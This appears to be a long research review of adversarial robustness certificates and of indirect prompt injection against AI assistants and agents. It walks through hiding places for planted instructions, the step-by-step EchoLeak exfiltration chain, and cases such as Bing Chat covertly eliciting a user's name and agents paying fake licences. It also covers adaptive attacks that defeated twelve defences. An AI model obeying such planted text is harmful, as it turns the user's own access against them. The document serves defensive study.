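Moderate noise already costs a lot of accuracy. Sun and colleagues report ImageNet results for a design that first cleans each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that works by removing noise. Each figure is the share of test images that the system labels correctly with a certificate of at least the given radius:

| Noise *σ* | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 |
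|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |

Their own method chooses *σ* separately for each image, then uses a second round of smoothing to certify that a small change to the image could not have altered the choice of *σ*. It certified 17.0% of images at radius 2 and labelled 74.0% correctly at radius 0, but the fixed *σ* of 0.5 did slightly better at radii from 0.5 to 1.5.

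Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took 14 seconds on a single graphics card with standard smoothing and 23 seconds with the new method. Classifying an image without certifying the result requires far fewer noisy copies of it, about 100 in this set-up.

### Networks with limited sensitivity

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) argue that smoothing is too slow and that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses. They instead build the guarantee into the network by limiting how fast its output can change as the input changes.

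A function has Lipschitz constant *K* if moving the input by a distance *d* never moves the output by more than *K* times *d*. Suppose a network gives a positive score for "watch" and a negative one for anything else. If the score is 0.3 and *K* is 1, no change shorter than 0.3 can bring the score to zero, so the certified radius is 0.3. In general, the certified radius is the size of the score divided by *K*. With more than two labels, the software does the same calculation for the winning label against each other label and takes the smallest result. The calculation needs only one pass through the network and has no sampling error.

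It is hard to find a *K* that is not far too large. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid one, but if each of 30 layers can stretch distances by a factor of 1.5, the product is about 190,000, and the certified radius is practically zero. Designers therefore use layers that don't stretch distances at all. LipNeXt relies mainly on orthogonal matrices, which rotate a vector without changing its length. To combine information from neighbouring parts of the picture, the network shifts some of its internal values sideways by one position. Hu and colleagues prove that, among the usual filters that slide over one channel of an image, only shifts (with or without a change of sign) preserve all distances.

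Earlier networks of this kind had mostly stayed below 100 million weights. LipNeXt has up to two billion, and its results kept improving with size:

| Test | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, with extra synthetic training images | 92.7% | 81.7% at radius 0.14, 55.8% at radius 0.42 |
| ImageNet, trained for a small radius | 57.0% | 41.2% at radius 0.14 |
| ImageNet, trained for a large radius | 41.0% | 22.4% at radius 1 |

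A change of length 0.14, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, moves each value by only a tenth of a colour step. At radius 1 on ImageNet, smoothing certifies more than twice as many images as LipNeXt (52.4% against 22.4%). However, smoothing needs thousands of passes per image and relies on a large pretrained classifier and a diffusion model.

Certified accuracy is also well below accuracy measured under attack. At an L2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the best network on the leaderboard classifies 85.0% of images correctly under attack, while fixed-noise smoothing in Sun and colleagues' tests certifies at most 57.0% at the same radius. Some of the difference may come from attacks nobody has found, and some from overly cautious proofs. The figures also describe different networks, so comparing them cannot establish how much each factor contributes.

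A proof also depends on the software that applies it. Talluri cites a study that found bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

### Detectors and purifiers

A developer can try to detect altered images or clean them before classification, instead of changing the classifier. A detector looks for statistical traces of an attack and rejects suspicious inputs. It is usually another model with its own gradient, so an adaptive attacker can add its score to the loss and search for a change that fools both models. Detectors that read a network's internal signals once seemed to work on adversarial images, but newer attacks defeated them, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues note in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025).

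Purification adds noise to an image and has a diffusion model remove it, in the hope of removing the attack as well. The defence did well in early tests, but researchers had computed the gradient through the diffusion model incorrectly and tried too few random draws. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues corrected both errors in 2025 and that the defence then failed, even when it took a majority vote over several cleaned copies. A second group confirmed the result.

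Randomised smoothing often uses the same kind of diffusion model as purification, but any guarantee it gives is still valid when the model cleans badly. Fewer copies agree, so *p* falls and the certified radius shrinks or disappears. Purification includes no such calculation, so a developer cannot tell from the output that an attack has got through.

### Attackers who ignore the budget

All these figures assume that the attacker stays within a stated distance of the original image, but a sticker, a different photograph or even a one-pixel shift can lie far outside any radius in the tables. A certificate also does not show that the network's answer is right. If a network mistakes a cheap watch for a Rolex, a certificate proves only that small changes to the image will not change that answer.

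Robustness to small changes doesn't always carry over to other changes. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy simulated fog. The ordinary network labelled 74.4% correctly, while the three hardened ones labelled between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Hardening does help on average across the kinds of damage in that test set, but an attacker can choose an unfavourable case like fog. Talluri describes a benchmark by Dai and colleagues with 16 models and nine types of attack. When the attacker could pick the most effective attack, accuracy fell below that of random guessing.

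Rando and colleagues accept that resisting small changes is necessary for security but say it is not sufficient. They call it a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade, and argue that the problems researchers now study in language models are worse in three respects:

- **Defining the problem.** A wrong label is easy to recognise, but a "harmful" answer has no formal definition. There is also no natural limit on the attacker, who may write any text at all.
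- **Solving it.** Gradient methods found the worst changes to images better than people could. For text, attacks written by people still beat automated ones, so a developer cannot train against the worst case or test for it by running a program.
- **Evaluating the result.** Researchers often have another language model judge whether an attack succeeded. A defence that filters answers with the same judge would get a perfect score whatever it let through. Companies also update their models without notice, which makes results hard to repeat.

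Rando and colleagues also discuss several replies. One is that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones, which were always this hard. Another is that some of the new problems are easier, because a model that must never explain how to build a bomb can refuse in every context, whereas a classifier has to label each picture correctly. They answer that an attacker can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions. A third reply is that newer models are harder to attack. They say this may be true of average attacks, but resistance to the worst ones has barely improved. They recommend that researchers who want to understand the weakness keep working on narrow, well-defined problems, because progress on broader ones is unlikely while the narrow ones remain unsolved.

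Small changes to images are still a practical concern. Zhang and colleagues' attacks on commercial models mostly changed each value by at most 8/255, so an encoder robust to changes of that size would have stopped many of them. But the figures in this section are for classifiers with a fixed list of labels. Both kinds of certificate compare votes or scores between labels, and a vision-language model that answers in free text may word its answer differently for every noisy copy. A developer could more easily certify a narrow decision, such as whether a picture is explicit, but the radii certified to date are much smaller than a change of 8/255 in every value.

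## Instructions hidden in pages, documents and images

Even if an image encoder resisted every small change to an image, a model using it could still read a sentence printed on a poster and might follow it as an instruction. An attacker needs no gradients or surrogate model to plant such a sentence, and only has to write it where a model will read it, preferably where people will not notice it.

### Why a model follows what it reads

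SQL injection exploits a similar weakness in databases. Many websites used to build database commands by pasting in a visitor's text, so a visitor who typed a fragment of a command into a search box could get the database to run it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as part of the command.

A language model has no such separation, because the operator's rules, the user's request and the fetched page all reach it as one sequence of tokens. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that software cannot check free-form language against a fixed format the way it can check a date or a postcode.

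Developers train a model to follow instructions by rewarding it for responses that fulfill requests. In most training examples the request comes from the user, so the model can earn the reward by learning to follow either the user's instructions or any instruction in its context. Training distinguishes between the two only if some examples contain an instruction from a third party that the model should ignore. Developers now add such examples, and the next section discusses the results.

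A rule against acting on instructions in documents would make many assistants useless, because people ask them to install a program according to its manual or do what a manager requests in an email. The model has to work out whose instructions to follow, partly from text that an attacker may have written. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem one can "solve" and then stop working on.

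### The first attacks through a third party

Users were the first to exploit this, by typing instructions into a chatbot to make it drop its rules or reveal its operator's instructions. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) asked what would happen if somebody else wrote the instructions and left them in a page or email the chatbot was likely to retrieve. They called this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker never uses the chatbot.

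Researchers tested hidden instructions on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which ran on GPT-4 and could read the page open in the user's browser. They put the instructions in HTML comments, which are part of a page's source code but are not displayed by browsers, and the assistant followed them. In one session, the instructions were to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion. A researcher posing as a journalist asked about the weather. The assistant asked about plans for the next day, then about work, then whether the journalist used a pen name. Once it had a name, it offered a link to a "secret online community" with a scrambled version of the name in the address, where the site's owner could have read it. The instructions had not specified any of these tactics.

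Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed a known prompt for breaking its rules, but did not block the same kind of text when it came from a web page.

For riskier tests, Greshake and colleagues built their own assistant on GPT-4 and gave it mock email, an address book and a memory. One planted email made the assistant forward the attack to the user's contacts, whose assistants might do the same. Another attack made it save some of the instructions to its memory. After a reset, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to look up the last conversation, and reading the saved instructions compromised it again. An attack on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, was less reliable. Instructions in a comment in an imported package could influence the suggestions, but the effect was much weaker inside a larger program.

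The researchers demonstrated these attacks on models from early 2023 but did not measure success rates. They showed that instructions and data were not "disentangled", and that the attack took far less skill than altering an image.

### What a person sees and what the software extracts

Whether a hidden instruction reaches the model depends on the software that processes the page. Bing Chat evidently received the comments in a page's source. Another assistant reading the same page might not receive them if its software extracts the text first or takes a screenshot.

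Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, tested this on a system of AI agents he runs at home. In September 2026 he published a fake council page listing a £52 yearly charge for garden waste bins. The page contained six instructions for any AI that read it. He hid one each in an HTML comment, a block styled not to display, white text on a white background, an image's alt text (a description for people who cannot see the picture), and a one-pixel element. The sixth was a visible note to AI assistants. The instructions included running a command, emailing his configuration files to an outside address and telling him the bins were free.

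His extraction software took the text from the page's source without applying the styling, so it kept both the white text and the block that browsers would not show. It dropped the comment and the alt text because it did not treat them as text. Four of the six instructions reached the model, including three that a person could not see on the page.

None of the four instructions worked. Saxton asked about the bins from his phone, in a run set up like his scheduled jobs, and through an agent that could run commands and send email. Each time, the system gave the right price and listed the four instructions as untrusted. He found no new file, task, email or agent afterwards. Three runs on one page, with instructions this blatant, are weak evidence of how the system would handle a subtler attack, and Saxton does not rely on the model's refusal.

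The table shows whether an instruction survives in each of three forms a model may receive a page in. Saxton's test covers the first three entries in the column for extracted text. The other entries follow from how the formats work.

| Where the instruction is | Page source | Extracted text | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML comment | Yes | No | No |
| Alt text of an image | Yes | No | No |
| White, one-pixel or undisplayed text | Yes | Yes | No |
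| Text positioned outside the visible page | Yes | Yes | No |
| Metadata for search engines | Yes | Depends on the extractor | No |
| Invisible Unicode characters | Yes | Yes, unless software removes them | No |
| Text in a font that draws the wrong letters | Yes | Yes | No |

Some agents receive a fourth form, the accessibility tree, which browsers build for screen readers. It can contain alt text and other labels that Saxton's extractor dropped.

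Unicode, the standard list of characters for computers, includes invisible characters, which have a code but no visible shape. One set of them mirrors the English alphabet, so a whole sentence can be hidden between two visible words. The hidden text survives copying and pasting, and many tokenisers break unfamiliar characters into bytes, so some of it can reach the model. Attackers can also use invisible characters to steal data. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office documents and email, that let a phishing email make the assistant search the user's inbox and put what it found into a link, written in invisible characters. The attack worked only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

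*AI Agent Traps*, a March 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, cites work by Xiong and colleagues in which a web page loads a doctored font. The page's source contains an instruction, but the font displays its characters as other, harmless ones. A person sees the harmless text, which also appears in screenshots, but a text extractor gets the instruction.

Documents have the same weakness. Franklin and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Keuper, which found that authors could influence reviewers who used a language model by hiding white or tiny text in a scientific manuscript. The text survived conversion to PDF and then to plain text, and it substantially increased the number of acceptance recommendations.

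An agent that works only from screenshots avoids everything in the table, but it still reads whatever is visible, including small print in a picture. Some images, like those from Trail of Bits, contain instructions that appear only after shrinking, so a filter has to examine the shrunken version to catch them. Franklin and colleagues also list hiding a message in the lowest-order bit of each colour value. This is less of a threat to a model that just looks at the picture, because the agent would normally have to run a decoding program on the original file, and resizing or JPEG compression usually destroys the message first.

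A website can also put the instructions in a page that it sends only to AI agents. Franklin and colleagues describe a method, published by Zychlinski in 2025, in which the server examines a visitor's browser, network address and behaviour for signs of an AI agent. A person who opens the same address to check it gets a page that looks identical but doesn't contain the instructions.

A hidden instruction can reach a model and still fail to change what it does. In Verma and Yadav's study of 280 web pages, instructions in metadata and accessibility labels changed models' summaries in 15% to 29% of cases, depending on the model. In the WASP test, simple instructions partly diverted agents in up to 86% of scenarios, but attackers achieved their whole goal far less often.

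### What attackers can aim at

Franklin and colleagues sort attacks by whether they target what the agent perceives, how it reasons, what it remembers, what it does, how it interacts with other agents, or what its human overseer believes. Some of these attacks contain no instructions, and a later section covers those that rely only on biased or false text.

An attack on memory can outlast the visit to the page, as it did in Greshake's test with the notes. Chen and colleagues, whom the DeepMind paper cites, planted records in agents' memories that affected the agents only when a later request contained a trigger. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time and hardly affected the agents' other work. If an assistant misbehaves months after reading a malicious page, its user may have no reason to suspect that page.

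Attacks on actions usually use the agent's permissions against its user. The planted text gets the agent to read private files and send messages, neither of which the attacker can do. Success rates vary widely. In studies cited in *AI Agent Traps*, instructions that looked like helpful guidance for the task got five agents with control of a browser to leak files and passwords in over 80% of cases, while simple "important message" instructions in a simulated bank got agents to email personal data to the attacker in about 20%. The agents and tasks also differed, so the wording alone can't explain the gap.

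There is less evidence for attacks on groups of agents and on overseers. The paper describes both as a more theoretical threat, likely to emerge as agents become common, although The Decoder quotes an X post by Matija Franklin saying that "every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks". However, in tests by Triedman and colleagues on systems where one agent assigns work to others, planted text made the coordinating agent run harmful code or leak data in 58% to 90% of cases.

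### What scans of the web have found

Laboratory tests do not show whether anyone is planting such text on real web pages. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that captures two to three billion web pages each month. The engineers first searched for typical phrases, such as a command to ignore earlier instructions. This was of little use alone, because most of the pages it found were articles about prompt injection. They then used Gemini, Google's language model, to assess whether each passage fitted the rest of its page, and people reviewed the remaining passages.

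Many of the real instructions were pranks, such as a request to change the assistant's tone. Some website owners wanted AI summaries to add context, and some wanted assistants to recommend their business over others. Others tried to keep AI systems away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. A few instructions were meant to steal data, and several pages carried commands to delete all the files on the user's machine. Google judged these unlikely to work. Most looked like experiments or pranks by individual website owners, and hardly anyone had copied the advanced methods that researchers had published.

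Between November 2025 and February 2026, the malicious category grew by 32%. Google gives no absolute numbers and does not say whether the figure accounts for differences in size between the snapshots. The search would have missed instructions in unusual wording, pages served only to agents, and most social media, which the archive leaves out. It gives a reasonable picture of crude attempts on ordinary web pages but would detect few careful attackers.

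The security software company Forcepoint published its findings in the same week. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, one page contained a complete PayPal transaction with step-by-step instructions for agents that can make payments, and another was designed to send AI-made payments to a donation link. Several websites shared a template, which Forcepoint took as a sign of organised tools. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

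Zscaler, which also sells security products, examined two schemes more closely in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. The first used a website posing as the documentation for a Python code library. Its operators had filled the site with search terms so that a programmer's agent would find it when looking for installation help. Text placed far outside the visible page claimed that developers could fix a certain error by buying a $3 licence key, and metadata for search engines repeated the claim with a payment link. A buyer would have received a fake key. Ten GitHub repositories led to similar websites.

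Zscaler's researchers built an agent that could browse and pay, gave it no spending limit, and ran it on the site with 26 models. Four models made the payment: Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent ran in a sandbox, and no real money moved. Zscaler does not say how many times it tested each model, so a model that did not pay might do so on another run.

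The effect of the hidden text is also unclear. The visible page offered human visitors the same fake licence, and Zscaler reports no test with the hidden text removed. A model that paid may have followed an instruction, or it may have relied on a false manual that could also mislead a hurried programmer.

The second website imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. It contained hidden text instructing AI systems to ignore their earlier directions and rank the fake address first. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when the researchers also supplied the content of the real DeBank site. GPT-5.4 accepted it when they supplied other sources but not the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when they supplied the fake page alone.

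Zscaler measured the behaviour of its own agent, though it calls the results "measurable real-world impact". The wallet on the licence site had received payments, but they were larger than the amounts the site asked for, and Zscaler suspects that they came from earlier frauds. Its report documents real attempts on the open web and a successful attack in a laboratory, but it does not identify any agent's owner who lost money. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor nevertheless says that the two campaigns resulted in "financial losses" (OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026)).

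### EchoLeak

The best-documented case in a commercial product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers at Aim Security, a company since absorbed by Cato Networks, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Both companies sell protection against such attacks. Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the employee's mail, files and chats and adding what it finds to the model's context. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how an outsider could use this to steal data:

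1. The attacker sends an employee an email. Microsoft ran a classifier to catch instructions aimed at Copilot, but this email never mentions AI and reads as though the instructions were for the employee. It passes.
2. The email is long, and its parts have headings such as a guide to staff onboarding or to leave of absence, with the same instructions under each. Copilot's search is therefore likely to retrieve some of it for many everyday questions.
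3. The employee asks Copilot such a question. The email enters the context alongside internal documents, with an instruction to take the most sensitive information there and add it to the end of a web address.
4. Copilot normally removed links to outside websites from its answers, but it recognised only the usual way of writing them. The attacker asks for a less common notation.
5. The attacker also asks for an image at that address instead of a link. A browser fetches images by itself, so the employee does not have to click on anything.
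6. The browser would load images only from a list of approved addresses. One of these belonged to Microsoft Teams and would fetch any other address on request. The image request goes through it, and the stolen data arrives at the attacker's server.

The email also contained a request never to refer to it "for compliance reasons", so Copilot's answer did not name it as a source.

The instructions were in visible text, disguised as routine office business, in an email that the employee might never open. The failures in the fourth and sixth steps were ordinary software faults that Microsoft could fix without changing the model. The weakness in the third step, where an outsider's sentence directs what the model does with internal documents, comes from the shared token sequence.

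Writers disagree about how new the attack was. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to extract data from a product in use. Willison calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia makes the narrower claim that EchoLeak required only that the user ask Copilot an ordinary question. Earlier attacks either required the user to click a link or direct the assistant to the attacker's page, or let the attacker steal only certain data.

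Microsoft finished its repair in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. The company rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also listed exploitation as "none" in its assessment, which appears in the public vulnerability record reproduced by GCVE (2025). The only data known to have leaked this way is therefore what the researchers took in their own tests.

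Some attacks of this kind would be hard for a victim to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and can connect to a user's Gmail account. An email with visually hidden text could make the agent look for sensitive messages in the inbox and visit a web address containing what it found. Because the agent ran on OpenAI's servers, this visit might have left no trace in the user's browser or in the logs of an employer's computers. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by early August 2025, and there is no evidence of a campaign against real users.

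## Training and filtering models against hidden instructions

Microsoft used a classifier to catch instructions planted in Copilot's input, but the EchoLeak email got past it because it was worded like an ordinary office memo. Developers can protect a model without redesigning the system around it by adding a classifier, changing the prompt, or training the model to ignore instructions from the wrong source. In published tests, many of these defences stop nearly every attack on a fixed list but fail against attackers who adapt to them.

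### What each defence changes

The defences that are easiest to add change only the text the model receives, so they require no retraining. In spotlighting, software marks the untrusted passage, for example by putting an unusual character between its words, and the operator tells the model never to obey text marked that way. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted passage, so that the real task comes last. Both rely on the model giving more weight to the operator's or user's instructions than to the attacker's, which are in the same context.

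Other defences change the model's weights. In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models on an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the operator's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything in a web page or a tool's output. In some training examples, instructions from two levels conflict, and the model is rewarded for following the higher one. The model still learns the ranking from examples, and must infer each passage's rank from markers and position.

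StruQ, also from 2024, trains a model on a fixed format in which special markers separate the request from the data. Software deletes any such markers from the data so that an outsider cannot forge them. The developer plants instructions in the data part of the training examples and teaches the model to answer as if they were not there. SecAlign, a later method, shows the model two answers to an input that contains a planted instruction, and trains it to prefer the answer that does the user's task over the one that obeys the planted instruction.

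A detector screens text without changing the model. It is usually a smaller classifier that reads incoming text and blocks whatever looks like an attack. Two more elaborate detectors test how a model behaves when it reads the text. DataSentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the suspicious passage. If the model doesn't repeat the word, it has probably followed instructions in the passage instead. MELON runs an agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call was probably prompted by the text it read rather than by the user's request.

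### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences, most of which had reported near-zero attack success rates. The team included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Ten of the defences target prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model break its rules.

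All the attacks repeat one loop: propose a text, try it on the defended system, score the result, and use the score to propose something better. The researchers ran the loop in four ways:

- The gradient attack estimates which token substitutions would help, as described earlier for text. The researchers found such attacks unreliable on language models and used this one only against RPO.
- For reinforcement learning, they let an attacking model make five tries in a row, each after seeing the result of the last, in 32 sessions per test case. They then adjusted its weights to favour what had worked.
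- In the search attack, a language model rewrites the most promising earlier texts, and the software keeps a varied pool of the best ones.
- Over 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it dealt with their text.

The table gives the highest success rate of the automated attacks on each defence.

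| Defence | What it does | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by its source | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised warning to the prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to break off harmful answers | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains on planted instructions in a fixed format | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the answer to the user's task | 96% |
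| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detectors | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks for a secret word | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | 95% |

The defences had looked much stronger against fixed attacks. On AgentDojo, a test environment for agents with tools, the standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign. Against MELON, a search-based attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, and 95% of the time when the attacker had a full description of it.

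The successful texts had little in common with the crude commands in older test sets. Some presented the attacker's task as a step that the agent had to complete before it could do the user's, which explains why repeating the user's request didn't help. Others imitated routine company rules or messages from the operator. A detector that blocked every such text would also block many genuine office documents.

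On a subset of the challenges where the researchers compared the two, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the human participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them. This fits Rando and colleagues' point that developers have a strong automated attack to train against for images but not for text. Nasr and colleagues see the failure of StruQ and Meta SecAlign as a repeat of early work on images, where training on attacks prepared in advance did not protect against new ones.

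These percentages count test cases in which the attacker eventually found a text that worked, so they don't measure how often a first attempt succeeds. The researchers deliberately gave the attacker a lot of computing power, and most attacks needed many queries to the defended system. They also tested the defences on different tasks and models, so the table can't be used to rank them. PIGuard's 71% may reflect a better detector or a search that stopped too soon. Against StruQ, the attacking model learned to raise its automated score by repeating the target phrase many times, which didn't test the defence. The researchers checked all successes by hand to exclude such cases.

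They still recommend detectors as one of several layers, because detectors are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks. Most of the planted text that Google found on the open web was unsophisticated.

### Pop-ups that hide where they lead

A detector cannot tell from a screenshot where a button leads. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes AdaptiveVPI, a benchmark that exploits this limitation. Each of its 360 pages shows a pop-up over a screenshot of a real website, such as Booking or Walmart. The pop-up prompts the visitor to confirm that they are human, sign in again, or allow notifications or a browser extension. Its button starts a download or opens a fake sign-in or permission page, and the destination appears only in the page's code.

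Half the pages are for computer-use agents, which see only the screenshot and click on coordinates. The other half are for browser-use agents, which also get a list of the page's clickable elements. An attack counts as successful if the agent requests the file, types anything into the sign-in form or grants the permission before a defence stops it.

The researchers tested ten defence configurations for the first kind of agent and eleven for the second, initially against fixed pop-ups and then against an attacker who adapted to each defence. This attacker knew how the defence worked, including its prompts and decision rules, but not its weights. The attacker had up to ten tries per page, counting the original pop-up, and saw the defence's response to each. A language model rewrote the pop-up, using at most 8 words in the title, 40 in the body and 3 on the button. It could also dim the background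 or change the background behind the fake form, but it could not alter the user's task, the button's destination or individual pixels.

Average success was 91.87% for computer-use agents and 91.99% for browser-use agents. The fixed pages had averaged about 78% and 81% against the same defences, and 92.0% and 89.3% with no defence at all. Most defences had therefore failed before anybody adapted to them, and three of the detectors never raised an alarm. Adaptation made the largest difference to the few that had worked:

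| Defence | Agent | Fixed pages | Adapted pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard, which checks image statistics and wording | Browser-use | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| SnapGuard | Computer-use | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| In-Context Defense, which gives the agent worked examples of caution | Computer-use | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| DeAction, which checks each action against the user's task | Computer-use | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| DeAction | Browser-use | 70.4% | 74.1% |

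SnapGuard's early success was partly accidental. Nearly all its alarms came from a check on image complexity, and the plain borders of the browser screenshots triggered that check.

For some defences, hiding the pop-up's purpose mattered more than adaptation. On an older benchmark whose pop-ups state the malicious task openly, a detector called WARD-2B cut the attacker's success against browser-use agents to zero. On the new fixed pages, the attacker still succeeded in 87.0% of runs. The researchers then retrained WARD-2B on their own attack pages, which cut success to zero again. But the retrained detector also raised an alarm on 76.7% of harmless pop-ups for browser-use agents and 38.9% for computer-use agents, compared with 1.1% before, so it may simply have learned to flag pop-ups in general. The comparison also used the fixed pages, so it does not show how well the retrained detector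 would work against a new round of adaptation.

The agents in the main tests all ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model. Pages that worked against it also worked against two other open models, with average success rates between 83.9% and 94.7%, but neither is a leading commercial model. A hurried person might also click many of these pop-ups, so the benchmark measures something closer to phishing than to following a third party's instructions.

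### Developers' figures and the number of attempts

The newest commercial models do much better than this in their developers' tests. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. An attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and in 2.0% within 15 attempts. The rate within 15 attempts was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

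According to TechFeed, Anthropic developed this benchmark with the security firm Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes that test AI models. It has 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and operating graphical interfaces, and it replaced an older test on which Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score. Anthropic competes with the companies whose models score worse, although it did not build the test alone.

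The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on the older Gray Swan test, a single very strong attack broke through Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did worse, with rates as high as 92%. These numbers don't show how much Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.5, because the attacks and the number of attempts both changed.

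If attempts are independent, a 1% chance of success per attempt gives a 63% chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts, by the formula in the first section. The measured rates grow more slowly than the formula predicts. The last column below shows its predictions, calculated from the rate for a single attempt.

| Model and test | One attempt | Measured with more attempts | If attempts were independent |
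|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, newer test | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, newer test | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If every scenario has a 1% chance of success per attempt, a hundred attempts raise the success rate to about 63%, but if the attack always works in one scenario out of a hundred and never works in the rest, the rate stays at 1% however many attempts are made. Real systems fall between these two extremes. The formula can also underestimate the success rate, because an attacker who learns from each failure may do better on later attempts.

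The second case is worse than its average suggests, because an attacker who finds the weak scenario can exploit it every time. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted attacks much better in some settings than in others. VentureBeat, citing the model's February 2026 system card, reports that attacks in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts, even without added safeguards. In the graphical interface, 78.6% of attacks succeeded within 200 attempts without the safeguards, and 57.1% still did with them. A company that knew only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of letting the same model operate a desktop.

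The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on browser agents running Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the ones attackers would use, that result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. This limit may not hold in practice, because attackers do not choose scenarios at random.

How far these figures apply to a determined attacker depends on who wrote the attacks. The newer benchmark contains 1,130 attacks, according to TechFeed. Nasr and colleagues warn against relying on a fixed list like this, however strong, because the attacker in their tests kept working until the particular defence failed. Anthropic has also reported that an adaptive attacker who combined several known techniques succeeded 1% of the time, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*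 describes even that rate as a meaningful risk.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, states that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

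### Whether the problem can be solved

According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The same month, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating it as another form of SQL injection, because the weakness may never go away completely. The centre advised organisations to limit the damage a successful injection can do.

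Three independent researchers, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), have tried to prove this expectation as a theorem in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. They define a property that they consider the minimum requirement for a secure agent: when the model decides whether to refuse a request, use a tool or write to its memory, the decision may depend on what the untrusted text means but not on how it is encoded. They argue that no training or filtering inside the model can guarantee this property.

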